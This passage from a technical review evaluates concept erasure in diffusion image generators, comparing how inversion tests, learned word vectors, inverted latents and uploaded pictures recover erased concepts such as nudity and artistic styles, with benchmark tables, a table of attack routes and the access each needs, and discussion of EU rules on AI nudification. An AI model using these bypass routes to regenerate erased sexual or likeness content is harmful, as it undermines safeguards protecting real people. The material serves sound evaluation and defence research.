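The share is 0 if the erased model does no better than a control model that never learned churches, and 1 if it does as well as the base model. If the success rates are 80 percent for the base model, 50 percent for the erased model and 20 percent for the control, the share is one half. The share measures performance on one test and may differ from the fraction of the knowledge that survived.

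In some tests, the base model and the control score almost the same. If the base model scored 95 percent and the control 90, an erased model's 92 percent would be nearly uninformative. With 50 pictures, the standard error of that score is about 4 percentage points, which is most of the 5-point gap between the base model and the control.

### Why almost any picture has a seed

The main objection to inversion tests is that the image they recover may come from content the user supplied rather than from knowledge left in the model. Deterministic sampling is close to an invertible map, so nearly any picture can be produced from some starting noise with nearly any smooth denoiser.

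Each inversion step has to solve the exact DDIM relation, z_t = a_t · z_{t−1} + b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅), for z_t. Suppose the denoiser's prediction changes by at most L times the change in z_t. Then putting two different guesses for z_t into the right-hand side gives results at most b_t · L times as far apart as the guesses. If b_t · L is below 1, feeding each result back in as the next guess converges to the equation's only solution. For a step from ᾱ = 0.50 to 0.45, b_t is 0.07, so any L below about 14 is small enough. Shorter steps allow a larger L.

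This argument does not depend on what the denoiser has learned. If a denoiser always predicts zero, each inversion step just multiplies the latent by a_t, and the final seed is √ᾱ_T · z_0. In Stable Diffusion, ᾱ_T is about 0.005, so the seed is a copy of the picture at 7 percent of its original contrast. Running the sampler forwards restores the contrast and returns the church perfectly, although this denoiser encodes nothing about churches or anything else.

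The starting noise has as many numbers as the latent it produces, so it can encode an entire picture. Finding starting noise that produces a church is therefore weak evidence that the model retains the concept. A better measure is the share of random noise inputs that produce churches, since a model that retains the concept should generate them from many different draws.

The same problem arises with other image generators, such as StyleGAN, an older type that makes a picture in a single pass. *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) reports that a StyleGAN and an encoder, both trained on faces, faithfully reconstructed churches, cats and bedrooms.

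### What a seed's likelihood leaves out

One possible reply is that a seed matters only if random sampling could plausibly produce it. Rusanovsky and colleagues scored seeds by their likelihood under the standard Gaussian for this reason. But that is only one part of the likelihood of the picture. For an invertible sampler, the change-of-variables formula gives

log p(z_0) = log N(z_T; 0, I) + log |det(∂z_T / ∂z_0)|

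The first term is the seed's likelihood. The second is the volume term, which measures how much inversion expands or shrinks a tiny region around the picture's latent. Random draws will produce pictures very close to a given church relatively often if those pictures correspond to a large region of noise, but hardly ever if the region is tiny, however ordinary the seed looks.

The volume term can easily dominate the log-likelihood because a latent has 16,384 dimensions. If inversion shrinks the region by 1 percent in every direction, the log-likelihood falls by about 165. By comparison, the log-likelihood of a random seed has a standard deviation of about 90.

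The zero-predicting denoiser shows how misleading the first term can be. Its seeds lie close to the origin, where the Gaussian density is highest, so the first term is about 8,100 higher than for an average random draw. But inversion shrinks every direction to 7 percent of its length, which makes the volume term about −43,400. The comparison by Rusanovsky and colleagues would flag such seeds as unusual because it measures differences from random noise in either direction. It would not detect a seed of ordinary length in a very small region.

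Researchers can estimate the volume term without calculating the full determinant, though this takes much more computation than scoring the seed. The most useful result would be how much the erasure lowered the likelihood of church pictures compared with unrelated pictures. Even that result would cover only the pictures tested, and the concept includes many others.

*An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a related approach to find out which training pictures a model has memorised. It inverts a picture to a distribution over all suitable latents rather than a single latent. An erasure test could likewise measure how widely the noise can vary before the church disappears.

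### Inversion without a prompt

Xiang and colleagues presented their inversion test, TINA, at CVPR 2026 and extended it to TINA+ in August. Both versions require white-box access to the erased model and a picture of the erased concept. The test inverts the picture into a seed, generates an image from that seed, and uses a classifier to check the image for the concept. Inversion and generation both use null text (an empty prompt), so an erasure that only redirects the concept's name has little effect.

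Standard DDIM inversion was too inaccurate for this test. TINA corrects each latent until it nearly satisfies the exact DDIM relation above (the fixed-point condition). The remaining error is the squared difference between the relation's two sides.

TINA's corrections had a large effect. For tench erased with ESD, standard inversion with a text prompt succeeded in 30 percent of cases, TINA with too few corrections in 46 percent, and full TINA in 70 percent. EasyInv, another inversion method, reached 24 percent without a prompt. All four were tested on the same erasure, so the differences came from the inversion, not from what the model had kept. A 70 percent success rate therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of the knowledge survived.

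Xiang and colleagues argue that inversion errors build up faster without a prompt to guide the predictions. But *TF-ICON* (2023), which combines parts of different pictures, reports that leaving out the prompt's information made inversion more accurate in ordinary models. The 30 percent result doesn't settle the disagreement, because the erased model counteracted the prompt's effect in that test.

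The TINA paper called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. The TINA+ paper no longer supports that claim. Xiang and colleagues had found that TINA could also reconstruct pictures through an untrained network with random weights.

### The energy score

TINA+ tries to rule out these false positives by checking how large the latent is at each step. The sum of its squared values, ‖z_t‖², is called its energy. Adding noise to a picture's latent z_0 in the usual way gives an expected energy of

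m_t = ᾱ_t · ‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · D

where D is the number of values in the latent. The variance of the energy is

v_t = 2(1 − ᾱ_t)² · D + 4ᾱ_t(1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖z_0‖²

The energy score compares the latent found by inversion with these values:

r_t = (‖z_t‖² − m_t) / √v_t

A latent scores 0 if it has the expected energy and −5 if its energy is five standard deviations too low. During inversion, TINA+ penalises scores far below zero but not scores above zero. It also adds ordinary random noise to the picture to skip the nearly noiseless first steps, where inversion is unstable.

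The zero-predicting denoiser would fail this check because its latents shrink and never gain the energy that noise should add. If the picture's latent starts with about D units of energy, the final score is about −90. Xiang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in the random network, where the energy moved opposite to the expected direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the energy followed the expected path reasonably well.

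At the last step, the energy score contains the same information as the Gaussian likelihood that Rusanovsky and colleagues used, so it can also fail to detect a faint church. The penalty would not apply to the seed from their shuffled-patches test, whose energy was too high.

### An untrained network as a negative control

An untrained network contains no information about Van Gogh or any celebrity, so every successful reconstruction from it is a false positive. Xiang and colleagues ran 50 Van Gogh pictures and 50 celebrity pictures through an untrained network. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the style or person in the result.

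| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style (%) | Celebrity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA, skipping the first steps | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

TINA's more accurate inversion produced more false positives than the standard method, as the invertibility argument predicts. TINA+ produced 0 out of 50 in this test, although the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Its pictures were also much less like the originals. For Van Gogh, the perceptual distance LPIPS rose from 0.361 with TINA to 0.651 with TINA+.

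Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty to prevent the energy collapse they had seen in an untrained network, then tested it on an untrained network. The result shows that the penalty prevents that failure, but a denoiser could have normal energy and still contain no knowledge of churches. Any reasonably trained denoiser predicts noise of roughly the right size, whatever pictures it was trained on. The check may therefore distinguish trained networks from untrained ones without showing whether a trained network contains knowledge of a particular concept.

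### TINA+ on erased models

Xiang and colleagues tested TINA+ on twelve erasure methods. Each cell below gives two success rates in percent, first for the best text attack in their comparison and then for TINA+. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Erasure method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76 / 86 | 32 / 60 | 66 / 90 | 58 / 84 | 46 / 64 |
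| Forget-Me-Not | 98 / 100 | 56 / 70 | 98 / 92 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 82 |
| SPM | – | 88 / 74 | 94 / 90 | 94 / 92 | 88 / 78 |
| Ablating Concepts | – | 77 / 72 | – | – | – |
| UCE | 79 / 97 | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 82 / 93 | 56 / 72 | – | – | – |
| RECE | 66 / 93 | 64 / 72 | – | – | – |
| SalUn | 15 / 74 | – | 68 / 90 | 80 / 90 | 18 / 72 |
| EraseDiff | – | – | 50 / 94 | 76 / 90 | 8 / 78 |
| Scissorhands | – | – | 4 / 90 | 24 / 90 | 6 / 80 |
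| AdvUnlearn | 23 / 92 | 2 / 68 | 8 / 92 | 16 / 88 | 8 / 80 |
| STEREO | 25 / 97 | 0 / 46 | 10 / 78 | 6 / 80 | 2 / 66 |

On average, the gap is largest for Scissorhands, AdvUnlearn and STEREO. For nudity, TINA+ succeeded in 92 percent of cases against AdvUnlearn and 97 percent against STEREO, while none of the text attacks exceeded about 25 percent. But the comparison leaves out a strong text attack, the learned word vector of Pham and colleagues, which in the earlier TINA paper reached 77 percent against AdvUnlearn on nudity, though only 17 percent against STEREO.

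The nudity scores also come from different sets of images. The percentages for TINA+ are consistent with a set of 118 images, while those for the two strongest text attacks are consistent with 142. This matters little for a gap of 70 points, but it makes small differences hard to interpret.

TINA+ also worked on PixArt, a generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, and ordinary prompts then produced none. TINA+ brought parachutes back in 42 of 50 cases (84 percent).

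### Recovery or reproduction?

The results for churches look a lot like reproduction of the supplied picture. Seven erasure methods score between 90 and 94 percent, while the best text attack on the same methods ranges from 4 to 98 percent. Scores should be similar across the models if the picture supplies most of the church, but they would also be similar if all seven erasures had left the model's knowledge of churches almost untouched.

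That second explanation is plausible for AdvUnlearn, whose text-encoder version doesn't change the denoiser. It is less plausible for Scissorhands, because the church model that Polowczyk and colleagues tested drew even ordinary scenes badly. If the model that Xiang and colleagues tested was similarly damaged, reproduction would better explain its 90 percent score.

The target pictures may also have made reconstruction easier. Xiang and colleagues generated them with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the base model of nearly all the erased models, so the pictures were typical of its output. Photographs, or pictures from an unrelated generator, would be a harder test. The tables also omit the base model's score, which is needed to calculate the recovered share.

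Other results suggest that the weights do contribute. For three celebrities, TINA+ succeeded in 96, 98 and 94 percent of cases after erasure with ESD, but in 94, 46 and 64 percent after erasure with STEREO. If the seed alone supplied the faces, the choice of erasure method shouldn't matter this much. The failures with Van Gogh's style also fit this explanation. In the TINA paper's examples for STEREO, the composition survived but the brushwork and bold colours did not, so the seed may have supplied the layout while the weights no longer supplied the style.

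But STEREO also damages unrelated concepts, so these failures may reflect general damage. Researchers could check by running the same celebrity pictures through a STEREO model with churches erased. If that model reconstructed them much better than the model with the celebrity erased, the loss would be specific to the person.

The additions in TINA+ hardly changed the results on erased models. For tench, TINA and TINA+ both averaged 72 percent over the five methods tested in both papers. For Van Gogh's style, the average over eight methods fell only from 69.5 to 66.8 percent, while the false-positive rate on the untrained network fell from 60 percent to zero. This is good evidence that TINA did not rely on energy collapse to work on erased models, but it doesn't rule out reproduction through latents of normal energy.

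Xiang and colleagues mapped 50 seeds for each of four erased concepts in two dimensions and saw little separation between the concepts, but the activations that the same seeds produced in erased models formed clear clusters. They conclude that the seeds activate the models' knowledge of each concept. However, each seed leads to a picture of a church, tench or other object, so activations should differ by concept as soon as the denoiser begins to work on those pictures, wherever their content came from. The same map for a model trained without the four concepts would be a useful comparison.

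### A trained network that never saw a church

An untrained network is a poor substitute for one trained without the concept. Its predictions have little to do with the noise in its input, while a network trained on other pictures has learned to remove noise, continue edges and render textures. Researchers would need to test TINA+ on a network trained without the concept to find out how often it counts reproduced content as recovered knowledge.

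Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran much of this experiment in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, although they were not studying erasure. They took a diffusion model trained only on dog faces and used standard DDIM inversion to reconstruct 1,000 pictures of other things. The table shows the mean absolute error, where lower is better.

| Pictures | Reconstruction error |
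|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 |
| Human faces | 0.073 |
| Churches | 0.074 |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 |
| Galaxies | 0.067 |

The dog model reconstructed churches about as accurately as dogs. Its results were not especially poor either, since older generators trained on human faces had errors of 0.062 to 0.092 on pictures of faces. A model can therefore reconstruct an image accurately without having learned the concept it shows.

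The energy score probably wouldn't have detected the problem. Zhu and colleagues report an average distance of 607.4 between the seeds of two dog pictures and 609.9 between those of two church pictures. Because the seeds were almost at right angles to each other, their energy can be estimated from these distances. The dog seeds had about 94 percent of the energy of random noise and the church seeds about 95 percent, so the churches would have scored slightly better than the dogs, which the model was trained on. This calculation covers only the final seeds, and a latent could have had unusual energy earlier in the inversion.

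A simple linear classifier distinguished church seeds from dog seeds with 99 percent accuracy, and human-face seeds from dog seeds with 97 percent. So the full set of numbers could still separate the seeds, even though Xiang and colleagues saw no separation in a two-dimensional map. A classifier like this can't show on its own whether a model contains knowledge of churches, because it may be detecting traces that the pictures left in the seeds.

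The dog model is small, takes no text and works directly on pixels, so the control result may not carry over exactly to Stable Diffusion. The inversion method also matters. *Few-Shot Image Generation by Conditional Relaxing Diffusion Inversion* (2024) used a different procedure, in which an embedding made for each picture guides the generation, and found that a model trained on faces could not reconstruct bedrooms even at the highest setting. Some procedures may therefore depend more on the model's knowledge than DDIM inversion does, which would make them better tests.

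### What random noise does to unfamiliar pictures

The dog model could reconstruct churches, but it produced only dogs when it started from ordinary random noise. Adding randomness during generation also pushed the output toward dogs. In one example, the deterministic sampler returned a human face from its seed, but the face gradually turned into a dog as Zhu and colleagues made the sampler more random.

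In tests by Lu and colleagues, by contrast, UCE and ESD models drew the erased concept more often when the sampler added standard random noise. The dog model drifted towards what it had learned, and if erased models do the same, they must still retain the erased concepts. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the erased models started from random noise with the concept's name in the prompt. Still, this is better evidence of recovered knowledge than an accurate reconstruction would be.

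Future inversion tests could use the same idea. Researchers would invert a church picture through an erased model, then generate many images from the resulting seed, adding a little fresh noise at each step. If the images remained churches but varied in their details, the weights would probably be supplying part of the concept. If they turned into castles or barns, the church probably came from the seed. The base model would also have to keep producing churches under the same test, because the added noise might destroy the picture whether or not the concept had been erased.

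### Stronger controls

The best negative control for an erased model would be the same generator retrained without the concept, but Rusanovsky and colleagues note that retraining a large model from scratch is often infeasible. Researchers could instead train two small models, one with images of churches and one without, then erase churches from the first and test whether TINA+ can distinguish the two.

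The control's training data would have to exclude pictures, such as views of towns, that show churches their captions don't mention. Otherwise, the control might still learn to generate churches, which would make an erasure look more complete than it was.

An easier control, which requires no training, uses a concept that the base model never knew. Researchers could photograph a newly made sculpture with an unusual shape, then invert the photographs through the erased model. If the model reconstructed the sculpture as well as it reconstructed churches, its success with churches would be no evidence of recovery. People could judge the match if no classifier recognises the object.

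Xiang and colleagues could have run a similar control. They tested PixArt on parachutes because it can't generate tench. Inverting pictures of tench through PixArt would have shown whether TINA+ can make the model produce a fish that it can't generate by name. Success would not have been conclusive, since PixArt may encode something about how tench look without connecting it to the word. But a high success rate would have made the 84 percent for parachutes much less convincing.

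Another approach is to ask for something absent from the reference image. Suppose the reference shows a tench from the side, and the erased model has to draw it from above using a prompt that refers to it only as "the same fish". The colour could come from the picture, but the shape of the back and the arrangement of the fins would have to come largely from the model. General knowledge of fish would help the model draw these, so a fair test needs details that distinguish tench from other fish and a control model trained on fish but not tench.

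New compositions alone don't prove recovery. Zhu and colleagues also generated new pictures of churches from models whose weights they hadn't changed. They inverted 1,000 church pictures into seeds, mixed these with random draws from a distribution fitted to them, and rejected about 84 percent of the candidates. The results had an FID of 64.8, close to the 62.5 and 66.3 from two methods that retrained the models. These figures are averages over four models and may include one that had been trained on churches. Even so, the experiment suggests that a large enough set of reference pictures can supply a general idea of a church as well as copies of individual pictures. Researchers should therefore compare each result with every picture they supplied, not just the closest one.

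### What counts as evidence of recovery

From strongest to weakest, the evidence ranks roughly as follows:

1. The erased model draws the concept from ordinary random noise, without a supplied picture, more often than classifier errors would explain. The noise contains no information about the concept, so its appearance must come from the weights.
2. With the same supplied input, the erased model draws the concept much more often than a similar model trained without it. This comparison also gives an estimate of how much performance survived.
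3. The concept returns from an input too small to contain much of its appearance, such as a learned word vector or a choice among a few random draws. General knowledge of similar objects may still explain some of these successes.
4. The model adds concept-specific details that the supplied picture doesn't imply, for example in the hidden region of an inpainting test like the one by Lu and colleagues. The value of this evidence depends on how often a model without the concept adds the same details.
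5. Inversion reconstructs the erased concept but fails on comparable objects that the base model never knew. This is a useful check, although the objects may also differ in how hard they are to reconstruct.
6. Inversion reconstructs the concept through latents of normal energy and fails on an untrained network, as with TINA+. This rules out one kind of false positive but not reproduction by a trained network.
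7. The model reconstructs the concept from inverted noise or a lightly noised photograph, with no negative control. The input may have supplied nearly everything, and if an add-on was attached, the add-on's own weights may have supplied the rest.

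## How much protection text-based erasure gives against other inputs

Erasure can be useful even if the model still holds visual knowledge of the concept, as long as it makes images of the concept harder to get than they are from the base model. A user can get an image of a church from the base model by typing "church", but with an erased model they may need more attempts, a photograph of a church, a copy of the weights or the skill to run an inversion.

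*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal methods, which aim to eliminate the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, from suppression methods, which target the trained model's outputs. The paper warns that treating them as interchangeable causes confusion about how far unlearning can help companies comply with the law.

An image generator can be protected against prompts for a concept even if the concept hasn't been removed from it. AdvUnlearn's text-encoder version removes nothing from the denoiser, yet it makes a concept much harder to get from a service that accepts only prompts. A model that lacks a concept can also still produce images of it. The dog-face model that Zhu and colleagues used had no knowledge of churches, but it rebuilt pictures of them after inversion.

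### Prompts and learned word vectors

*M-ErasureBench*, which Weng, Liao and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, measures how well erasures withstand text prompts, learned word vectors and inverted latents. They erased ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains its added modules against altered prompts. For each class they used five short prompts with 30 random seeds each. They report the concept reproduction rate, the percentage of images in which an object detector finds the erased class.

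For the second kind of input, they learned a word vector from each reference picture, put it into the same prompts and generated images from random noise. The white-box version learned the vector on the erased model itself, while the black-box version learned it on the base model as a surrogate and transferred it to the erased model. In a third version, they also added slight noise to the reference pictures. The table shows the average reproduction rates in percent.

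| Input | Base model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Altered prompt (Ring-A-Bell) | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Vector learned on the erased model | – | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Vector learned on the base model | – | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, with noise added to the pictures | – | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |

The models still sometimes drew the erased class when the prompt simply named it. At these rates, a user needs on average about 4 images to get the class from ESD, 5 from UCE and 7 from Receler, so repeating the prompt would often be enough. The rates differ widely between classes. Receler's models drew automobiles in 51 percent of images but dogs in only 2 percent.

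ESD and UCE gave almost no protection against a vector learned on the erased model, which is fairly good evidence that those models had kept their knowledge of the classes. Vectors learned on the base model worked much less well, perhaps because they resemble the class's ordinary name, which the erasure already suppresses. Weng and colleagues think adding noise to the pictures helps because it shifts the meaning of the learned vector.

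They call white-box access "rarely realistic", which is a fair description of hosted services but not of openly released models.

The black-box tests have a different weakness, because they used the base model itself as the surrogate. A user who has that model can generate an airplane by typing "airplane", so erasing a concept from a copy of a public model gives no protection against someone willing to download the original. The black-box results are more relevant to a service with a private base model, but an attacker's surrogate would then be a poorer match.

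### Inverted latents and the choice of prompt

For the third kind of input, Weng and colleagues used DDIM inversion to turn pictures from the base model into starting noise. They then generated images from that noise with an empty prompt, the word "image", the word "object" or the class name. They list only one prompt for each setting, which suggests they also used it for the inversion. Each cell below gives the *M-ErasureBench* reproduction rate in percent, first for inversion through the erased model and then through the base model.

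| Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92.9 / 57.3 | 94.9 / 95.2 | 94.4 / 79.0 |
| "image" | 70.7 / 40.7 | 74.7 / 58.9 | 77.3 / 44.8 |
| "object" | 55.7 / 53.1 | 47.9 / 36.9 | 56.9 / 54.4 |
| Class name | 57.5 / 39.5 | 91.2 / 34.7 | 59.7 / 28.0 |

The paper's main claim is that erased concepts are reproduced more than 90 percent of the time when users have white-box access and supply something other than text. With inverted latents, the rate exceeds 90 percent for all three methods when the prompt is empty, but among the other prompts, only for UCE with the class name. With learned vectors, the rate for Receler was also below 90 percent, at 56 percent.

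The detector found the class in 96.1 percent of the base model's pictures, so a rate of 93 to 95 percent means nearly all the pictures still showed it. The erasures therefore give little protection against inverted latents. The rates don't show how much of the concept the models retain, because an inverted latent itself preserves information about the concept, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge, and they include no negative control.

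With an empty prompt, UCE's rate is 95 percent whether the surrogate used for inversion is the erased model or the base model. This is consistent with the edit barely changing the null-text prediction. ESD's rate falls from 93 percent with the erased model to 57 percent with the base model, which suggests that its null-text prediction drifted during training. Noise from the base model then no longer fits the erased model, but a user who has the erased weights can compensate for the drift by running the inversion through them.

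The prompt results are harder to attribute to the erasure. For ESD, naming the erased class lowers the white-box rate to 57.5 percent, but the harmless word "object" lowers it slightly more, to 55.7 percent. The cause may be the guidance strength of 7.5, which can distort reconstructions unless the prompt is empty. UCE's replacement for an erased name may act almost like an empty prompt, which would explain why its models reproduced the class more often with the name than with "object". The benchmark does not run the same latents through the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from guidance.

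Weng and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to invert pictures into starting noise, then generated images from that noise with the erased version 1.4 models and an empty prompt. The recovery rates were 89.9 percent for ESD, 78.1 for UCE and 90.5 for Receler. They report that these rates are consistently higher than with the matching surrogate, but the rate for UCE fell from 95.2 to 78.1 percent. They suggest that mismatched noise falls outside the region where the model learned to suppress the class, an explanation that also fits UCE poorly because UCE doesn't train on latents. Since the two versions of Stable Diffusion are closely related, the test is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar commercial model.

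### Which erasures keep some effect

Receler gave the best protection against learned vectors, probably because it trains against altered prompts and a learned vector also enters through the text input. But its protection varied by object. Vectors learned on the erased model raised the rate from 2 to 92 percent for dogs and from 15 to 90 percent for trucks, but only from 3 to 18 percent for birds and from 9 to 23 percent for horses.

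Training against prompts doesn't always protect against learned vectors. In tests on nudity in *BARRIER* (2026), AdvUnlearn and STEREO both kept the success rates of two prompt attacks below 5 percent. Pham and colleagues' learned vector succeeded 66.3 percent of the time against AdvUnlearn and 4.2 percent against STEREO. STEREO's training against embeddings probably explains the difference, but that training gave little protection against TINA+, which starts from a picture.

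None of the three methods in *M-ErasureBench* protected much against latents inverted through the erased model with an empty prompt. The paper also introduces IRECE, a defence for this case that acts during generation. ESD's partial resistance to noise from the base model seems accidental, and another ESD model might drift less or in a different direction.

### What each route requires

Researchers often test erasures against a narrower range of users than a model will have. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) considers an adversary who can inspect the released model but attacks it only through prompts. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) lists non-prompt attacks separately from attacks on the weights. Kim and Qi sort attacks by whether they need access to the diffusion model.

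When judging protection, it helps to specify what a user has, which may be a picture without the weights or the weights without a picture. The last column below describes what a typical hosted service might offer, though services vary.

| Route | Picture of the concept | Weights | Direct control of the latent | Add-on or other extra | Available on a hosted service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random draws | No | No | No | None | Yes |
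| Altered prompt | No | For some searches | No | None | Yes, unless a filter blocks the prompt |
| Image-to-image | Yes | No | No | None | If it accepts pictures |
| Inpainting | Yes, partly hidden | No | No | Mask | If it offers masks |
| Adjusted picture and prompt | Yes | RECALL: yes; REFORGE: no | No | REFORGE: a separate public model | REFORGE only, if the service accepts pictures |
| Borrowed shape (ConceptAgent) | No, a similar object | No | No | A multimodal language model | If it accepts pictures |
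| Learned word vector | Yes | Erased model or surrogate | No | Custom vector | Rarely |
| Inverted noise | Yes | Erased model or surrogate | Yes | None | Rarely; a seed number is not enough |
| Optimised noise (IVO) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Guide model | No |
| Image-prompt adapter | Yes | To attach the adapter | No | Adapter | If the service has built one in |
| ControlNet | No, a structural map | To attach the ControlNet | No | ControlNet | If the service has built one in |
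| Handover from the base model | No | Both models | Yes | None | No |
| Fine-tuning | Usually | Yes | No | Training software | If it offers custom training |

The two non-text inputs in *M-ErasureBench*, learned vectors and inverted latents, are among those a hosted service is least likely to accept. The benchmark doesn't test ordinary uploads or masks, which a service can offer more easily. Its high white-box rates therefore apply more to open models than to hosted ones. For uploads, the black-box tests by Zou and colleagues are a better guide.

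A reference picture can also be useful on a service that accepts only text. Kim and Qi describe PEZ, a method that uses CLIP to find a prompt that closely matches a picture, without access to the diffusion model.

A hosted service can filter prompts and finished images, check uploads, and limit how many images a user makes. When someone runs the model locally, the change to the weights is the only protection left.

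### What a user with a picture gains

Many of these routes start from a picture of the erased concept. A user who supplies a photograph of a church and gets back nearly the same photograph has gained very little, since an image editor could have done as much. On this argument, an erasure needn't prevent the model from regenerating a picture the user already has.

The argument works well for the highest rates in *M-ErasureBench*, which come from inverted latents with an empty prompt. These largely reconstruct the reference picture. Learned vectors have somewhat lower rates but are more useful to an attacker, because they work with random noise and new prompts. A user with one picture of a dog could ask for dogs in other poses and places. Receler's 56 percent for learned vectors is therefore a more serious failure than its 94 percent for inverted latents. It still provides real protection compared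 with UCE, whose rate for learned vectors is 90 percent.

The argument is weaker for artistic style. A user with one painting can ask a model to apply its style to a photograph or a new scene. For a living artist, new pictures in the same style may do more harm than another copy of an existing one. The painting may supply much of the style, so even completely erasing that style from the model's weights might not prevent such imitation. *M-ErasureBench* tests only everyday objects, so it doesn't measure how much protection erasure gives for artistic styles.

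### Edited photographs of real people

The argument fails most clearly when a user alters a photograph of a real person, because the new image can harm that person. In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features. A wave of non-consensual sexualised images of women and girls followed on the social network X (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Euronews (2026) reported that by early January 2026 Grok was creating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of which involved children. The European Commission opened a formal investigation, and X later introduced restrictions.

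The Grok case shows that a hosted service can make picture editing available to huge numbers of people, and that users wanted to make pictures that the original photographs could not replace. It doesn't show that any erasure method failed, because nothing suggests that Grok relied on concept erasure.

Erasure can help in some of these cases. A photograph of a clothed person supplies the face and the pose, but the nudity has to come from the model's weights. The user must therefore usually name it in the prompt, and text-based erasure is designed to block that request. None of the *M-ErasureBench* tests covers this situation, because the reference pictures already show the erased class. A test that tries to add an erased concept to a picture that lacks it would be closer to the harm that occurred.

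Erasing a person's likeness gives much less protection. If the user uploads a photograph of that person, the face is in the input, and the model needs only general knowledge of bodies, clothes and settings to make a new picture. Even a model that had never learned the person's face might do this well.

European lawmakers responded to the harm by amending the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

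The regulation distinguishes between copies and new images, much like the argument about the user's gain. Changing the background or contrast of an existing intimate image doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. An edit that does either falls under the ban. This exception doesn't apply to child sexual abuse material.

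For companies that provide AI systems, the European Union rules concern protection more than removal. Companies may develop models that are technically able to make such images, but they may not market a system for that purpose. They also break the rules if their system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that doesn't require significant technical modification. The rules' examples of safeguards include data cleaning, prompt guardrails and content filtering, but not concept erasure, although the list is open-ended.

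A company that invites users to edit pictures can clearly foresee that they will upload photographs, which requires no technical modification. If its erasure worked only against prompts, it would therefore probably need other safeguards. It is less clear how the regulation treats a user who downloads a model and loads a learned vector or attaches an adapter. The regulation makes some allowance for how a company releases its system, including as open source.

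The ban also excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts, even though these can cause harm. It may therefore not cover images like the AI-generated ones of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, which circulated online (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

A user refused by one model can also turn to another. On the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by Politico (reported in UA.News, *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*).

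## Erasure methods designed to withstand image and latent inputs

ESD's training has two gaps that a picture can exploit. The loss doesn't constrain the null-text prediction, and the model rarely trains on latents that clearly show the concept. Newer methods try to close gaps like these. Some train the weights on pictures of the concept or on scores for the finished image, while others leave the weights alone and step in as the image forms. (Komaei Koma and colleagues' adaptive noise sampling also looks beyond the prompt, but only to random starting noise.)

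### Training against pictures

SafeGen (2024) was an early attempt to erase a concept without relying on text. It changes only the self-attention layers, which receive no text directly. It trains the model on image triplets to steer explicit images towards corrupted ones while leaving harmless images intact. Co-Erasing, which Li, Xu and colleagues introduced in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, fine-tunes the denoiser against an image prompt and a text prompt together.

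In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) tested both methods on image-to-image generation, along with three text-based erasures and a new method of their own. They generated 800 nude pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and gave them to each erased model with a prompt that named nudity. Generation started halfway through the usual steps, where ᾱ_t is about 0.28. At that point the picture has a weight of 0.53 and the noise has a weight of 0.85, so the picture's layout and many of its smaller features survive. A second test started from a single picture without nudity.

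The table shows the percentage of results in which NudeNet still detected nudity, calculated from the paper's removal rates. FID was computed on images generated from ordinary prompts.

| Method | Nude starting picture | Starting picture without nudity | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 19.59 |
| ESD | 87.6 | 12.8 | 23.63 |
| RECE | 71.4 | 39.4 | 22.12 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 9.0 | 24.00 |
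| SafeGen | 81.2 | 40.8 | 22.61 |
| Co-Erasing | 90.3 | 6.2 | 26.97 |
| ForceForget | 3.6 | 0.0 | 26.73 |

Training on pictures gave SafeGen and Co-Erasing no clear advantage when the starting picture already showed nudity. For Co-Erasing, this is probably because it trains against image prompts, which reach the denoiser as a short summary, while an uploaded picture arrives as a noised latent. Training against the summary doesn't necessarily change how the denoiser treats the latent.

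Co-Erasing also does considerable damage to concepts it wasn't meant to erase. After it erased Van Gogh's style, pictures in his style differed from the base model's by a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.59, and pictures in other artists' styles differed by 0.51. For ForceForget, the distances were 0.46 for Van Gogh's style and 0.12 for other artists' styles.

### Rewarding safe pictures

ForceForget uses reinforcement learning. The model generates a picture, other networks score it, and training makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely. The reward is

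r = λ₁ · r_safe + λ₂ · r_align

The first part comes from an image classifier:

r_safe = s_neutral − 2 · s_unsafe

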